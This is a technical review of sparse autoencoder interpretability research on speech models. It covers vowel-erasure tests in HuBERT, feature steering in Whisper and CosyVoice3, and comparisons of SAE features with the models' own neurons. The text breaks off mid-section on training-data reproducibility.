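Phoneme labels and written descriptions cover one feature at a time, so they cannot show how many features distinguish two sounds. Researchers can test this by training a classifier on only part of the dictionary. They either keep a handful of features and check whether the classifier still recognises the sound, or remove features until it fails. If only a few features carried information about a sound, both the number needed to recognise it and the number removed to erase it would be small. Aparin and colleagues ran both tests on spoken vowels in HuBERT. One or two features were enough to recognise a vowel, but they had to remove 1,152 features to erase the letter "A".

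### The vowel experiment

The recordings come from AVLetters2, in which five people pronounce the letters of the English alphabet. Aparin and colleagues used the vowel letters because they considered their articulation simpler. The removal test on HuBERT's twelfth layer had four steps:

1. They split the recordings five to two between training and testing, with every speaker and letter in both parts.
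2. They ranked all 6,144 features by how well each one separates the chosen letter from the others, as measured by the Fisher score.
3. They removed features from the top of the ranking and trained a new classifier on the rest after each removal.
4. They tested each classifier on all the vowels, to see whether the other letters suffered too.

The classifier is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the remaining activations $z$ into a probability:

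$$p(\text{A} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

Aparin and colleagues represent each feature by its highest activation on any frame when they analyse whole recordings. Retraining the classifier after each removal matters because a classifier trained only once would fail as soon as it lost the features with the largest weights, even if a hundred others carried the same information.

Aparin and colleagues scored the classifier with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. After 1,152 removals, or 19 per cent of the dictionary, the classifier could hardly recognise "A" at all. The other vowels stayed above 0.75 until more than 27 per cent of the features, about 1,660, were gone. For about 500 removals, then, the classifier had lost "A" but could still recognise E, I, O and U. They conclude that at least some features are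 specific to one vowel. The gap supports this conclusion, because the classifier would have lost all five vowels together if every feature served them equally.

The opposite test started with no features and added them one at a time from the top of the ranking. One or two features were enough to tell one vowel from the others with high accuracy, and about 50 gave close to perfect accuracy for every vowel. The same held for HuBERT's own activations.

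This second test used accuracy, which is easier to score well on. If the five letters are equally common, a classifier that always answers "not A" is right 80 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 90 per cent with one feature would be only halfway from that baseline to a perfect score. According to its caption, the accuracy plot comes from the ninth layer, while the removal plots come from the twelfth, so the two numbers may describe different dictionaries.

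### Few features or many

In the abstract, Aparin and colleagues take the removal result as a sign that the features are well separated, because erasing a concept requires removing "only 19-27%" of them. In the main text, the other vowels start to fail when 27 per cent are removed. Aparin and colleagues also compare the result there with SAEs for text, where removing tens of features can erase a concept such as gender or occupation, and conclude that speech is more redundant and more distributed.

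The main text's comparison is the better guide to localisation. An average frame activates 50 features, so 1,152 is the number that 23 frames would activate if they had no features in common. The percentage may also make 1,152 look too small, because five people saying single letters probably do not activate the whole dictionary, which also contains features for music and noise. If only 2,500 features ever fired on these recordings, 1,152 would be 46 per cent of them.

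But the comparison with text depends on the classifier. Aparin and colleagues obtained the figure of 1,152 from a logistic regression without regularisation, meaning without any penalty on large weights. They repeated the test with scikit-learn's default L2 penalty, which minimises

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right) + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the chosen letter and −1 for any other, and $C$ is 1. With this penalty, 160 to 400 removals were enough, or about 3 to 6 per cent of the dictionary. That is still more than tens, but the gap is much smaller.

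They distrust the lower figure because the penalty limits what the classifier can extract, so information may still be present when the classifier fails. Suppose, for example, that one remaining feature fires at 0.01 on every "A" and never on another letter. To add 5 to the weighted sum, it needs a weight of 500, for which the penalty is 125,000. The five-to-two split suggests seven recordings of each letter by each speaker, which would make 175 vowel recordings, 125 of them for training. Fitting all 125 perfectly would lower the first term by less than 90 compared with guessing, so the classifier will leave the feature almost unused, even though the feature identifies "A" without error.

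The higher figure also has a weakness, which they acknowledge: there are more features than training recordings, so the unpenalised classifier converges poorly and is numerically unstable. With thousands of features and 125 recordings, a weighted sum can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, and the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Many different sets of weights fit the training data perfectly but can give different answers on new recordings. After 1,152 removals, 4,992 features remain, about 40 for every training recording. The classifier may have failed on "A" because it could not find the remaining information among so many irrelevant features. However, it still identified the other vowels under the same conditions, so a complete breakdown is unlikely.

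The order of removal may instead have inflated the count, because the Fisher score rates each feature alone. The first thousand may include many whose removal changed nothing, and a better-chosen few hundred might have erased "A" as thoroughly. The test set is also small. With 50 test recordings, ten would be of "A", and each one the classifier misses lowers recall by ten percentage points. The data support "hundreds or more" better than any exact count. Tuning the penalty strength on held-out recordings at each step would give a more reliable figure than either extreme.

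Letter names also differ from phonemes. Only "E" is a single steady vowel. "A", "I" and "O" are diphthongs, in which the tongue moves from one vowel position towards another, and "U" begins with the glide that starts "yes". A feature for that glide would distinguish "U" perfectly from the other four letters without responding to a vowel. In running speech, it would also fire on "yes" and "year". Because the speakers said each letter alone, the test also leaves out the neighbouring sounds that change how people pronounce a vowel. A feature that suffices in this test might miss most instances of the same vowel in a sentence.

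### Copies and parts

A large removal count can arise because the features are copies of one another or because each carries part of the information. Suppose 100 features carry information about "A" and half of the test recordings are of "A". If the features are copies, each fires on every "A" recording and on nothing else. If they are parts, each fires on 60 per cent of "A" recordings and 40 per cent of other recordings, independently of the other features, and the classifier counts how many are active.

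| Features left | Accuracy with copies | Accuracy with parts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 98% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% |
| 10 | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Whether features are copies of the same information or each carry a part of it, nearly all of them must be removed before accuracy approaches chance. The two cases are therefore better distinguished by how many features are enough on their own, since one copy gives the same accuracy as a hundred, while one part does little better than chance. The removal curves also differ, because accuracy stays flat and then drops suddenly with copies but declines steadily with parts.

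The vowel data fit copies better, since one or two features are enough for the classifier to work, but hundreds or more must be removed before it fails. The data rule out a code made only of weak parts, because no feature in such a code would do well alone. But they do not show that all 1,152 features are copies. One excellent feature and a thousand weak ones would give the same two results, because the excellent feature would be enough on its own and the weak ones would keep the classifier working without it.

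Another measurement by Aparin and colleagues makes literal copies unlikely. They counted two features as duplicates if both fired on more than half of the frames where at least one fired. On audiobook speech, only 219 of the 6,144 features in HuBERT's last layer had a duplicate. But features can still act as copies over a whole recording without sharing a frame. For example, if one feature fires at the beginning of every "A" and another at the end, either one identifies the recording.

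Repeating the first test after removing the top 500 features would show how many of the remaining features the classifier needs to recognise "A". If one or two are still enough, the dictionary holds many copies. If the number has risen to dozens, the dictionary holds a few strong features and many weak ones.

### Accents

Aparin and colleagues ran similar tests on accents, with 1,500 recordings each of American, British, Indian, Irish and Scottish speech. Here the classifier received the 768 numbers that the SAE's decoder rebuilt from the remaining features. The 7,500 recordings far outnumbered the classifier's inputs, which avoids the main weakness of the vowel experiment.

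Erasing accent information required removing about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary. Removing random features was less effective, so the ranking was useful for finding features that matter. Recognising accents and emotions, each with five classes, also took many features. Accuracy levelled off at 500 to 3,000 features, compared with 10 to 150 for telling male from female speakers or clean from noisy recordings.

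Accents therefore seem to be spread across more features than vowels are. Aparin and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the many cues that an accent combines, including the pronunciation of particular phonemes, rhythm and intonation. A feature for the Scottish "r", for example, cannot help identify the accent in a sentence without an "r". But part of the difference may arise because sorting recordings into five accents is harder than separating one vowel from the rest. The classifier may also have relied partly on speakers' voices, if the same speakers appeared in both training and test recordings.

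### Steering Whisper and CosyVoice3

Both experiments removed features after HuBERT had processed the audio. They show what information a classifier can extract from the features, but the speech model may not use that information. To learn what the model uses, researchers have to change features while it runs, which they call steering, and observe its output.

Aparin and colleagues did this in Whisper to reduce false detections of speech in recordings of noise and music. They trained a classifier to predict these errors from SAE features, took the 100 features with the largest weights, and changed each one in the direction that the classifier associated with fewer errors:

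$$x_{\text{steered}} = \hat{x}\big(f(x) + \alpha s\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, and $s$ is 1 or −1 for each chosen feature and 0 for the rest. At $\alpha = 1$, false detections fell by about 70 per cent, while the word error rate on clear speech rose from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. At $\alpha = 3$, false detections almost vanished, but the word error rate rose to 98.4 per cent. Steering caused only part of the drop in false detections. On one noise collection, passing the activations through the SAE without changing any feature had already lowered the false detection rate from 0.51 to 0.36.

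Koriagin and colleagues steered single features in CosyVoice3, the text-to-speech system for which they had written automatic descriptions. At each speech token, they encode the model's vector with the SAE, add to one feature, decode the result and put it in place of the original vector. The change is

$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar{Z}$$

where $\bar{Z}$ contains a typical activation scale for each feature and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They tested three features in layer 20 with 40 voices and 10 texts, and measured the results with other models.

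| Feature | Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14834, laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 at $\alpha = 60$ |
| 11402, speaker's gender | Probability of a male voice | 0.629 | 0.944 at $\alpha = -50$; 0.063 at $\alpha = 50$ |
| 3024, speech rate | Duration of voiced speech | 3.96 s | 10.57 s at $\alpha = -50$; 2.75 s at $\alpha = 50$ |

Steering the gender feature works in both directions and for prompts from both male and female speakers. Koriagin and colleagues report that the spoken words stayed the same. So a single feature can control a property that listeners notice, which neither a selectivity score nor a classifier could have shown.

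These three features are probably not typical. Koriagin and colleagues searched for candidates by scoring small sets of steered samples, so they selected features partly because steering worked. A strength of 50 is also hard to judge. If $\bar{Z}$ is a feature's average over only the tokens on which it fires, the edit is 50 times the feature's normal strength. If the average also includes the tokens on which the feature is zero, a feature that fires on one token in 50 would only reach its normal strength.

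The experiment shows that raising feature 14834 is sufficient to produce laughter in CosyVoice3, but not that the feature is necessary, since other features might have the same effect. A researcher could test whether it is necessary by setting it to zero and prompting the system for laughter. If the system still produced laughter, other features would have to be able to produce it too.

### Recognition compared with control

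A feature that predicts a property well may have no influence on it. Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, tested this for 55 properties, such as pitch, loudness and noise, in six text-to-speech models. For each property, they found the two features that best separate recordings with and without it, trained a classifier on those two, and then steered the model with the same pair. They corrected the F1 score for the score of an always-positive classifier:

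$$nF_1 = \frac{F_1 - F_{1,\text{null}}}{1 - F_{1,\text{null}}}$$

Steering changed pitch and loudness strongly in some models. But across the 55 properties, prediction and control were only weakly correlated in Qwen3-TTS, the model that Diwan and colleagues studied most closely, and hardly at all in the Fish models. In layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS, two features predicted the duration of a recording well, yet steering them barely changed it. In layer 26, two features predicted the spectral centroid (the energy-weighted average frequency of a sound) poorly, but steering them could raise it. Large numbers of random directions in the model's activations were also good predictors, but steering with them had almost no effect.

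HuBERT's vowel features could be like the duration features. One or two of them identify a vowel, but without an intervention nobody knows whether later processing depends on them. Diwan and colleagues' results also vary with the model. Steering pitch through SAE features worked well in Qwen3-TTS and the Fish models but poorly in Higgs TTS 2. In Higgs TTS 3, steering through SAE features severely damaged the speech.

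### Clamping features for prosody

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, intervened on a larger set of features in four language models that accept audio. They studied prosody, which is the pitch, timing and loudness of speech. The models had to classify speech as a question or a statement, as happy or sad, or as neutral or angry. The words in each pair were the same or nearly the same, so the answer depended on the voice.

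The models often answered wrongly even though their internal activations distinguished the two cases. Peng and Nuchged therefore tried to change the answer by editing SAE features in a late layer, at the position where the model is about to answer. They first estimated how much each feature contributes to the answer:

$$a_j = f_j \,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for one answer over the other, and the derivative measures how much $m$ changes when feature $j$ changes slightly. They averaged $a_j$ over the recordings of each class and ranked the features by the difference. The smallest set that accounted for 95 per cent of the total contained 33 to 102 features, at most 0.5 per cent of the dictionary. They then moved only these features towards their average for the desired class:

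$$\tilde{f}_j = f_j + \alpha\,(\mu_j^{+} - \mu_j^{-})$$

In 17 of the 18 usable combinations of model, recordings and contrast, recall for the desired class reached at least 0.99 at some steering strength. Qwen2.5-Omni went from recognising 46 per cent of the questions to all of them, and DeSTA2.5-Audio from 3 per cent to all. The exception was Phi-4 on neutral and angry voices in one collection, where recall rose from 0.09 to 0.78.

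Recall alone overstates these results, because a model that answered "question" to every recording would also have a recall of 1. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that the edit biases the model towards one answer rather than selectively restoring the correct one. When they applied a similar edit to the whole activation vector, strong versions also changed the model's answer from right to wrong on some recordings of the opposite class.

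The features may not be specific to prosody, either. In Phi-4, feature 465 contributes most in all five combinations of contrast and recordings, from questions to angry voices. In Qwen2.5-Omni, feature 16335 is among the top three in all five. A feature that affects the choice between "question" and "statement" as well as between "happy" and "sad" might represent something about choosing between two offered answers. This is more likely because the method ranks features by their effect on the answer words, not by their response to the sound.

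Peng and Nuchged found that 33 to 102 features were enough to change an answer. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features from HuBERT before a classifier could no longer recognize a vowel. These counts do not contradict each other because the two studies measured different effects.

### Steering a single phoneme

Nobody appears to have steered a single phoneme with SAE features. Koriagin and colleagues found features described as /k/ and "ing" in CosyVoice3 but steered only laughter, gender and speech rate. None of the 55 properties in the study by Diwan and colleagues is a phoneme. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered age, gender and accent, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) steered emotion.

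Properties such as gender are easier to steer than phonemes because they last for a whole recording, so the same edit can apply at every step. A phoneme lasts about a tenth of a second, or two to three speech tokens in CosyVoice3, so an edit has to begin and end at the right moment without changing the neighbouring sounds.

Choi and colleagues came closest, without an SAE. They took a voicing vector $v$ from WavLM's last layer, the difference between the averages for voiced and unvoiced consonants, and added it only to the frames of the phone that they wanted to change:

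$$\tilde{R}_t = \begin{cases} R_t + \lambda v & \text{if frame } t \text{ belongs to the phone} \\ R_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A vocoder, a separate network trained to turn WavLM's vectors back into sound, produced the audio. Adding the voicing vector to [p] gives [b], and changing $\lambda$ gives intermediate degrees of voicing. Choi and colleagues tested eight properties this way, including nasality and lip rounding. For each property, acoustic measurements of the new audio changed in the expected direction as $\lambda$ increased.

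The voicing vector has 1,024 numbers, any of which may be nonzero, so the experiment shows that one direction can control voicing, but not that one SAE feature can. An SAE trained on the same layer might represent that direction with a single feature or divide it among dozens. Comparing the voicing vector with the SAE's decoder directions would be a simple first check. The edit also comes after WavLM's last layer, so the result shows how the vocoder uses voicing, not how WavLM does.

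CosyVoice3's feature 1225, described as /k/, would allow a more direct test. A researcher could generate the word "tea" and raise the feature only during the first consonant. If listeners heard "key", the feature would be sufficient to produce /k/ in that word. The researcher could then generate "key" with the feature set to zero. If listeners still heard /k/, CosyVoice3 would have to be producing it from other features.

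## Sparse features compared with the model's own neurons

If a speech model's own neurons are at least as selective as an SAE feature, the feature's selectivity doesn't show that the autoencoder has separated anything. Without using SAEs, researchers have found many neurons in speech models that respond mainly to one sound or a few similar ones. Few studies directly compare neurons with SAE features, and the most thorough one concerns language models.

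The result of comparing features with neurons depends on which numbers count as neurons. In each transformer layer of HuBERT-base, they could be the 768 numbers in the layer's output vector or the 3,072 numbers inside its MLP, each of which passes through the nonlinear function GELU. Sadov explains why a single number is more likely to have a meaning inside the MLP. One could rotate the axes of the output vector and adjust the weights before and after it without changing the model's behaviour, so nothing in the architecture ties a property to one axis. Rotating the axes inside the MLP would change what the model computes, because GELU acts on each number separately. Researchers call axes that are fixed in this way a privileged basis.

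Suppose an output vector has two numbers, with affricates along (1, 1) and nasals along (1, −1). The first number rises for both classes, while the second rises for affricates and falls for nasals. An SAE that recovers the two directions has a pure feature for each class, but it has only rotated the axes, because two orthogonal directions fit in two dimensions without superposition. Higher selectivity in SAE features than in the output vector's individual numbers is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has resolved superposition.

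### Neurons in Whisper

Ellena Reid (posting on LessWrong as EllenaR, 2023) examined the MLP neurons of Whisper tiny in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*. She listened to the clips that activated each neuron most, out of 10,000 two-second clips, and named the sounds for 40 of the first 50 neurons in the third of the encoder's four layers. For 37 of them, the name is a speech sound or a short sequence, such as "m", "th" or "eer". The other three respond to noise or to a microphone turning on. Neuron 18 responds to "ch", so at least one of the model's own neurons looks like an affricate detector.

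Naming neurons after the clips that activate them most can make them seem more selective than they are. The version of *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023) on Reid's website includes clips from lower activation levels, where neuron 1 responds to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". She calls both neurons polysemantic. Sadov repeated the test for neuron 1 and was less convinced, because the sounds he heard all resemble "j", and a neuron that tracks one sound might respond weakly to similar ones. His argument is stronger if a polysemantic neuron must respond to unrelated properties, since "sh", "ch" and "j" share a hiss and a hard "c" differs from a hard "g" only in voicing.

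Sadov's own doubts concern negative activations. The lowest activations of neuron 0 fall on "m", just as its highest ones do, and peaks in neuron 1 often have a dip on either side. He takes the dips as evidence that the neuron does not encode a sound linearly. The shape of GELU may explain them instead:

$$\text{GELU}(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$$

Here $u$ is the neuron's input and $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. An input of −3 gives an output of −0.004, an input of −0.75 gives −0.17 (the lowest possible value), and an input of 2 gives 1.95. If the input rises from −3 to 2 during a sound and then falls back, the output dips to −0.17 on the way up and again on the way down. Sadov saw dips of −0.15 to −0.17, which is consistent with this, so the dips may only mark the start and end of a sound that the neuron detects in the ordinary way, with a positive output.

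Reid and Sadov also trained SAEs on the output vectors of Whisper tiny's layers. EllenaR reports features for "r", "n", "p" and "l", among others. Neither scored neurons and features on the same frames, so their posts do not show whether the neurons or the features are more selective.

Sadov informally tested steering a single phoneme, an experiment that published papers lack. When he turned down a feature for "th" while Whisper tiny transcribed a recording, "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript. Two of Reid's 50 neurons are also labeled "th". Turning those down while the model transcribes the same recording would show whether the SAE was needed for this effect.

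### Property neurons

Lin and colleagues replaced listening with counting. They studied MelHuBERT, a simplified HuBERT that takes a spectrogram as input, and ranked the MLP neurons of a layer by absolute activation on each frame. With the top 1 per cent counted as active, about 31 of the 3,072 neurons are active on every frame. The set for phone $k$ contains the neurons that are active on more than 1 per cent of that phone's frames:

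$$S_k = \{\, j : P(\text{neuron } j \text{ active} \mid \text{phone } k) > 0.01 \,\}$$

The average neuron is active on 1 per cent of any phone's frames, so every neuron that is more active than average passes this threshold. A neuron active on 1.1 per cent of a vowel's frames counts the same as one active on 60 per cent.

Lin and colleagues then divided 39 phones into 15 vowels, 15 voiced consonants and 9 unvoiced consonants. For group $i$, the set $N_i$ contains the neurons that belong to $S_k$ for at least 80 per cent of the group's phones, which means 12 vowels, 12 voiced consonants or 8 unvoiced ones. The group neurons $G_i$ are those in $N_i$ and in no other group's set. The property neurons $P$ are the group neurons of all the groups together:

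$$G_i = N_i \setminus \bigcup_{j \neq i} N_j, \qquad P = \bigcup_i G_i$$

The table applies these rules to five invented neurons. Each number is the count of phones whose set includes the neuron.

| Neuron | Vowels (of 15) | Voiced consonants (of 15) | Unvoiced consonants (of 9) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 3 | 0 | Vowel neuron |
| B | 13 | 13 | 1 | Discarded, in two groups' sets |
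| C | 15 | 15 | 9 | Discarded, in all three sets |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | Discarded, in no group's set |
| E | 12 | 11 | 7 | Vowel neuron |

Neuron B could be a clean detector of voicing, and neuron D could be a clean detector of affricates, which belong to both consonant groups. Lin and colleagues also tried treating each phone as its own group, but that version would discard D too, because D belongs to the sets for two phones. Neuron E responds to 30 of the 39 phones and still counts as a vowel neuron, because it is one phone short of qualifying for each of the other two sets.

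The subtraction removes neurons like C, so the method cannot measure how common broadly active neurons are. A model in which 90 per cent of neurons responded to every phone could still produce a list of property neurons. Counting the neurons in all three sets $N_i$ before subtracting would show how many are broadly active.

Lin and colleagues checked whether the sets $S_k$ reflect phonetics by mapping the phones so that those with similar sets lie close together. Vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants formed separate clusters, which were tightest in layer 8. The nasals lay together, and "r", "y", "w" and "l" lay between the vowels and the other consonants. As with Parra's clusters of frames, this pattern involves many neurons, none of which needs to be selective.

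The property neurons for phones, gender and pitch overlapped, especially those for gender and pitch. This overlap is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because women's voices are higher on average, so a neuron that responds only to pitch would qualify for both sets.

Lin and colleagues tested whether property neurons matter by pruning about 80 per cent of MelHuBERT's MLP neurons and then continuing its training. Keeping the property neurons preserved phone recognition, speaker identification and pitch reconstruction better than keeping the neurons with the largest weights. They did not try keeping the broadly active neurons, which might have been just as useful.

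Lin and colleagues also erased the neurons for one gender in a MelHuBERT fine-tuned to identify speakers, by setting their output weights to zero. Erasing the male neurons raised the error rate by 22.43 percentage points for men and 2.24 for women. Erasing the female neurons raised it by 18.58 points for women and 4.1 for men. Neurons found by counting, without an SAE, can therefore have a selective effect on a speech model. But fine-tuning had tightened the gender clusters, so the separation may be less clean in the original model. They did not repeat the test with vowel or consonant neurons.

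### Speaker neurons and other class-specific neurons

Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, adapted the method to speakers and met a limit: the more groups a property has, the fewer neurons qualify. Suppose that each neuron has a 10 per cent chance of belonging to any group's set, independently of the others. With $n$ groups, the share of neurons that belong to exactly one set is

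$$n \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{\,n-1}$$

The figure is 24 per cent for 3 groups, 7 per cent for 39 and 0.03 per cent for 100. So there may be few phone-specific neurons because there are many phones, which would tell us little about the model.

A typical collection of speech has far more than 100 speakers, so the researchers grouped recordings into two clusters by i-vector, a numerical summary of the voice in a recording. One cluster was 97 per cent male and the other 90 per cent female, which makes the resulting "speaker" neurons closer to gender neurons. They also sorted frames into three clusters of sounds, mainly vowels, a mixture of vowels and voiced consonants, and mainly consonants. A neuron belonged to a voice cluster's set only if it responded to those voices in all three sound clusters:

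$$G_g = \bigcap_{c=1}^{3} G_{g,c}$$

The set $G_{g,c}$ contains the neurons active on more than 1 per cent of the frames in voice cluster $g$ and sound cluster $c$. The researchers kept the neurons specific to one voice cluster and those specific to one sound cluster.

The kept neurons made up about 28 per cent of MelHuBERT's MLP neurons. When the researchers removed the others in one step, speaker identification accuracy fell only from 64.0 to 63.0 per cent. It fell to 54.1 per cent when they removed the same number of neurons based on weight size alone. The phone error rate rose from 8.2 to 9.1 per cent in both cases, so keeping neurons specific to a sound cluster was no better than using weight size for recognising phones. A neuron that distinguishes vowels from consonants may be of little use for telling "s" from "f".

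Those neurons did help to identify speakers. With more gradual pruning, accuracy was 52.7 per cent when both kinds of neuron were protected, 49.9 when the voice neurons were unprotected and 48.8 when the sound neurons were unprotected. A neuron's selectivity for one property is therefore a poor guide to which tasks depend on it. Lin and colleagues relate the result to earlier evidence that phonetic information helps models to represent speakers.

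In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) looked for neurons specific to emotions, languages, musical genres and other classes in M2D, a general audio model trained without labels. They ranked its 36,864 MLP neurons by the entropy of their activation frequencies and examined the lowest 1 or 2 per cent. Almost every class had its own neurons, about 100 on average. But because the cut-off is a percentile, the search would always find some relatively selective neurons, so it cannot show how common selective neurons are.

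Kawamura and colleagues got mixed results from zeroing neurons. Zeroing 22 neurons common to anger and happiness lowered accuracy on those two emotions, while zeroing random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. They also zeroed 26 neurons common to classical music and jazz, and highlight a rise in accuracy on two other genres, country and pop.

### SAEs compared with the neurons of language models

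None of these studies of neurons includes a matched SAE. Fereidouni and colleagues made that comparison in language models, using their separability score, which is higher when a unit's activations differ more between concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features scored higher than neurons on all five sets of labels, including four besides parts of speech:

| Labels | Neurons | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
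|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

The "neurons" here are the numbers in the output vector of the last transformer layer, which has no privileged basis. Some of the gap could therefore come from rotating the axes.

The score also favours rare features, because any unit whose activations all belong to one concept gets the maximum of 1. Every neuron in the original model is active on every input, so this rule can only raise the scores of SAE features. If a feature fires $n$ times at random among $k$ equally common concepts, all its activations belong to one concept with probability

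$$k^{\,1-n}$$

If features fired at random across four concepts, one that fired once would always respond to a single concept, and one that fired twice would have a 25 per cent chance of doing so. The researchers excluded rarely active features from later tests, but the score is defined as an average over every unit. A larger dictionary may therefore score higher partly because it has more rare features.

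Those later tests, in which Fereidouni and colleagues suppressed one concept at a time, are better evidence because they measure the effect of changing the units. Their own method shrinks each activation $x$ according to how typical it is of the target concept $c$:

$$\tilde{x} = \left(1 - \frac{g_c(x)}{\sum_m g_m(x)}\right) x$$

where $g_c$ is the distribution of the unit's activations on concept $c$. If a value is nine times as likely under the target concept as under all the others combined, it shrinks by 90 per cent. Values far from the unit's average for the target concept stay as they are, because the distributions are unreliable there.

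In Gemma-2-2B, this method was more selective with SAE features than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. For news topics, changing neurons reduced accuracy on the target topic by 35 percentage points more than on the other topics. With SAE features, the difference was 58 to 63 points.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers set the most active units for a concept to zero. SAE features then did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, accuracy fell as much on the other parts of speech as on the target. Either the strongest features for nouns also matter for verbs, or the researchers removed so many features that almost nothing useful was left.

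The more precise SAE features also did more damage in the other model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Suppressing a part of speech through SAE features raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 7.1, compared with 0.3 through neurons. The SAE features did more damage on the other four sets of labels as well.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* criticises the separability score for needing concept labels from outside the model. This is less of a problem in speech research, where forced alignment already provides phone labels, and the same comparison would be possible in HuBERT.

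### The raw-neuron baseline in speech

The nearest equivalent in speech is the vowel test by Aparin and colleagues. One or two units were enough for this test, whether they were SAE features or values from HuBERT's output vector. By this measure, the SAE did not concentrate vowel information in fewer units than HuBERT did.

But the test may be too easy to reveal an advantage. Suppose the average difference between "A" and the other vowel letters is random on each of the 768 axes, with a typical size of one standard deviation. The largest of the 768 differences will be a little over three standard deviations, which is enough for about 95 per cent accuracy with two equally common classes. The best axis would therefore look like a vowel detector even if the axes had no special relation to vowels. Choosing the best of 6,144 SAE features makes such a chance match even more likely.

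Aparin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAE features had no advantage over linear probes in several classification tasks on language models. But a linear probe can succeed even if no single number in the model's activation vector is selective.

A harder test would be to detect single phones in running speech, using the same frames and held-out speakers for every kind of unit. The MLP neurons are the most demanding baseline, because GELU gives them a privileged basis. An SAE trained on those neurons would receive exactly the same information. Since it would have more units than the MLP, a fair comparison would include random samples of equal size as well as the best unit of each kind. Keeping only the 50 largest MLP activations on each frame would also match the sparsity of the dictionaries in *AudioSAE*.

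The researcher could also test a copy of the output vector with randomly rotated axes. If the original 768 numbers were no more selective than the rotated ones, finding that SAE features were more selective than the original numbers would provide little evidence about superposition. The SAE would have added selectivity if its best feature for "ch" also had a clearly higher F1 score than the best MLP neuron, but if the scores were equal, it would have recovered a detector that the speech model already had.

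## How the result changes with model, layer, dictionary and random seed

An SAE feature is specific to one trained dictionary, whereas neurons are part of the speech model and are the same for everyone who loads the same HuBERT checkpoint. Retraining the SAE with a different random seed, dictionary size or L0 gives a new list of features, and a feature that looked selective or polysemantic in the old list may have no counterpart in the new one.

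### Random seeds

Aparin and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same HuBERT activations with different random seeds and compared the frames on which their features fire. Their measure, which they also used to count duplicates within one dictionary, is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}(a,b) = \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{|F_a \cup F_b|}$$

Here $F_a$ is the set of frames on which feature $a$ fires. A feature has a match if its IoU with some feature in the other dictionary is above 0.5. For example, two features that each fire on 1,000 frames must share at least 667 of them to match. An IoU above 0.5 is equivalent to an F1 score above 0.67 when one feature is used as a detector of the other.

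The table shows how many of the 6,144 HuBERT features have a match. The last column compares the finished SAE with a checkpoint from halfway through training.

| Layer | Other seed, speech | Other seed, sound events | Other seed, music | Halfway checkpoint, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 447 | 363 | 1,532 |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 1,395 | 1,517 | 2,495 |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 2,292 | 2,537 | 3,637 |
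| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 2,725 | 3,390 | 5,049 |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 1,826 | 2,267 | 4,340 |

Aparin and colleagues write in their abstract that over 50 per cent of features remain consistent across seeds. For speech, this is true at layers 10 and 12 but not at the three earlier layers. For music, it is true only at layer 10, and for sound events it is not true at any layer. They report no second seed for Whisper, so the evidence comes only from HuBERT.

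Part of the instability in the early layers may come from unfinished training. Only a quarter of the layer 1 features match any feature from the halfway checkpoint, so the dictionary was still changing a great deal in the second half of training. Dead features, which cannot match anything, may also lower the counts. Aparin and colleagues report that the number of live features stayed at least twice the width of the model's vectors, which means at least 1,536 live features for HuBERT-base. If layer 1 had only that many, its 419 matches would be 27 per cent of the live features, compared with 7 per cent of all features.

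Sparse features are unlikely to match by chance. Two unrelated features that each fire on a share $p$ of frames have an expected IoU of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.004 at the average firing rate in *AudioSAE*. But the expected IoU exceeds 0.5 once $p$ exceeds two thirds, so two features that fire on most frames will match regardless of what they respond to. A high match rate among such features would therefore be weak evidence that retraining recovers the same ones.

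Aparin and colleagues do not break the matches down by phoneme label, so nobody knows whether the selective features are among the stable ones. This matters especially for claims about a single feature, such as Parra's that feature 3233 favours affricates, because they depend on that feature having a counterpart in a second dictionary. A claim about proportions could hold without one if every dictionary contained roughly the same share of affricate detectors but divided the affricates among them differently.

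### Training data

Work on language models suggests that the amount of training data affects reproducibility more than it affects reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It paired each SAE's features one to one with those of the reference to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as strictly recovered if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities exceeded 0.7.

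For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the results were as follows:

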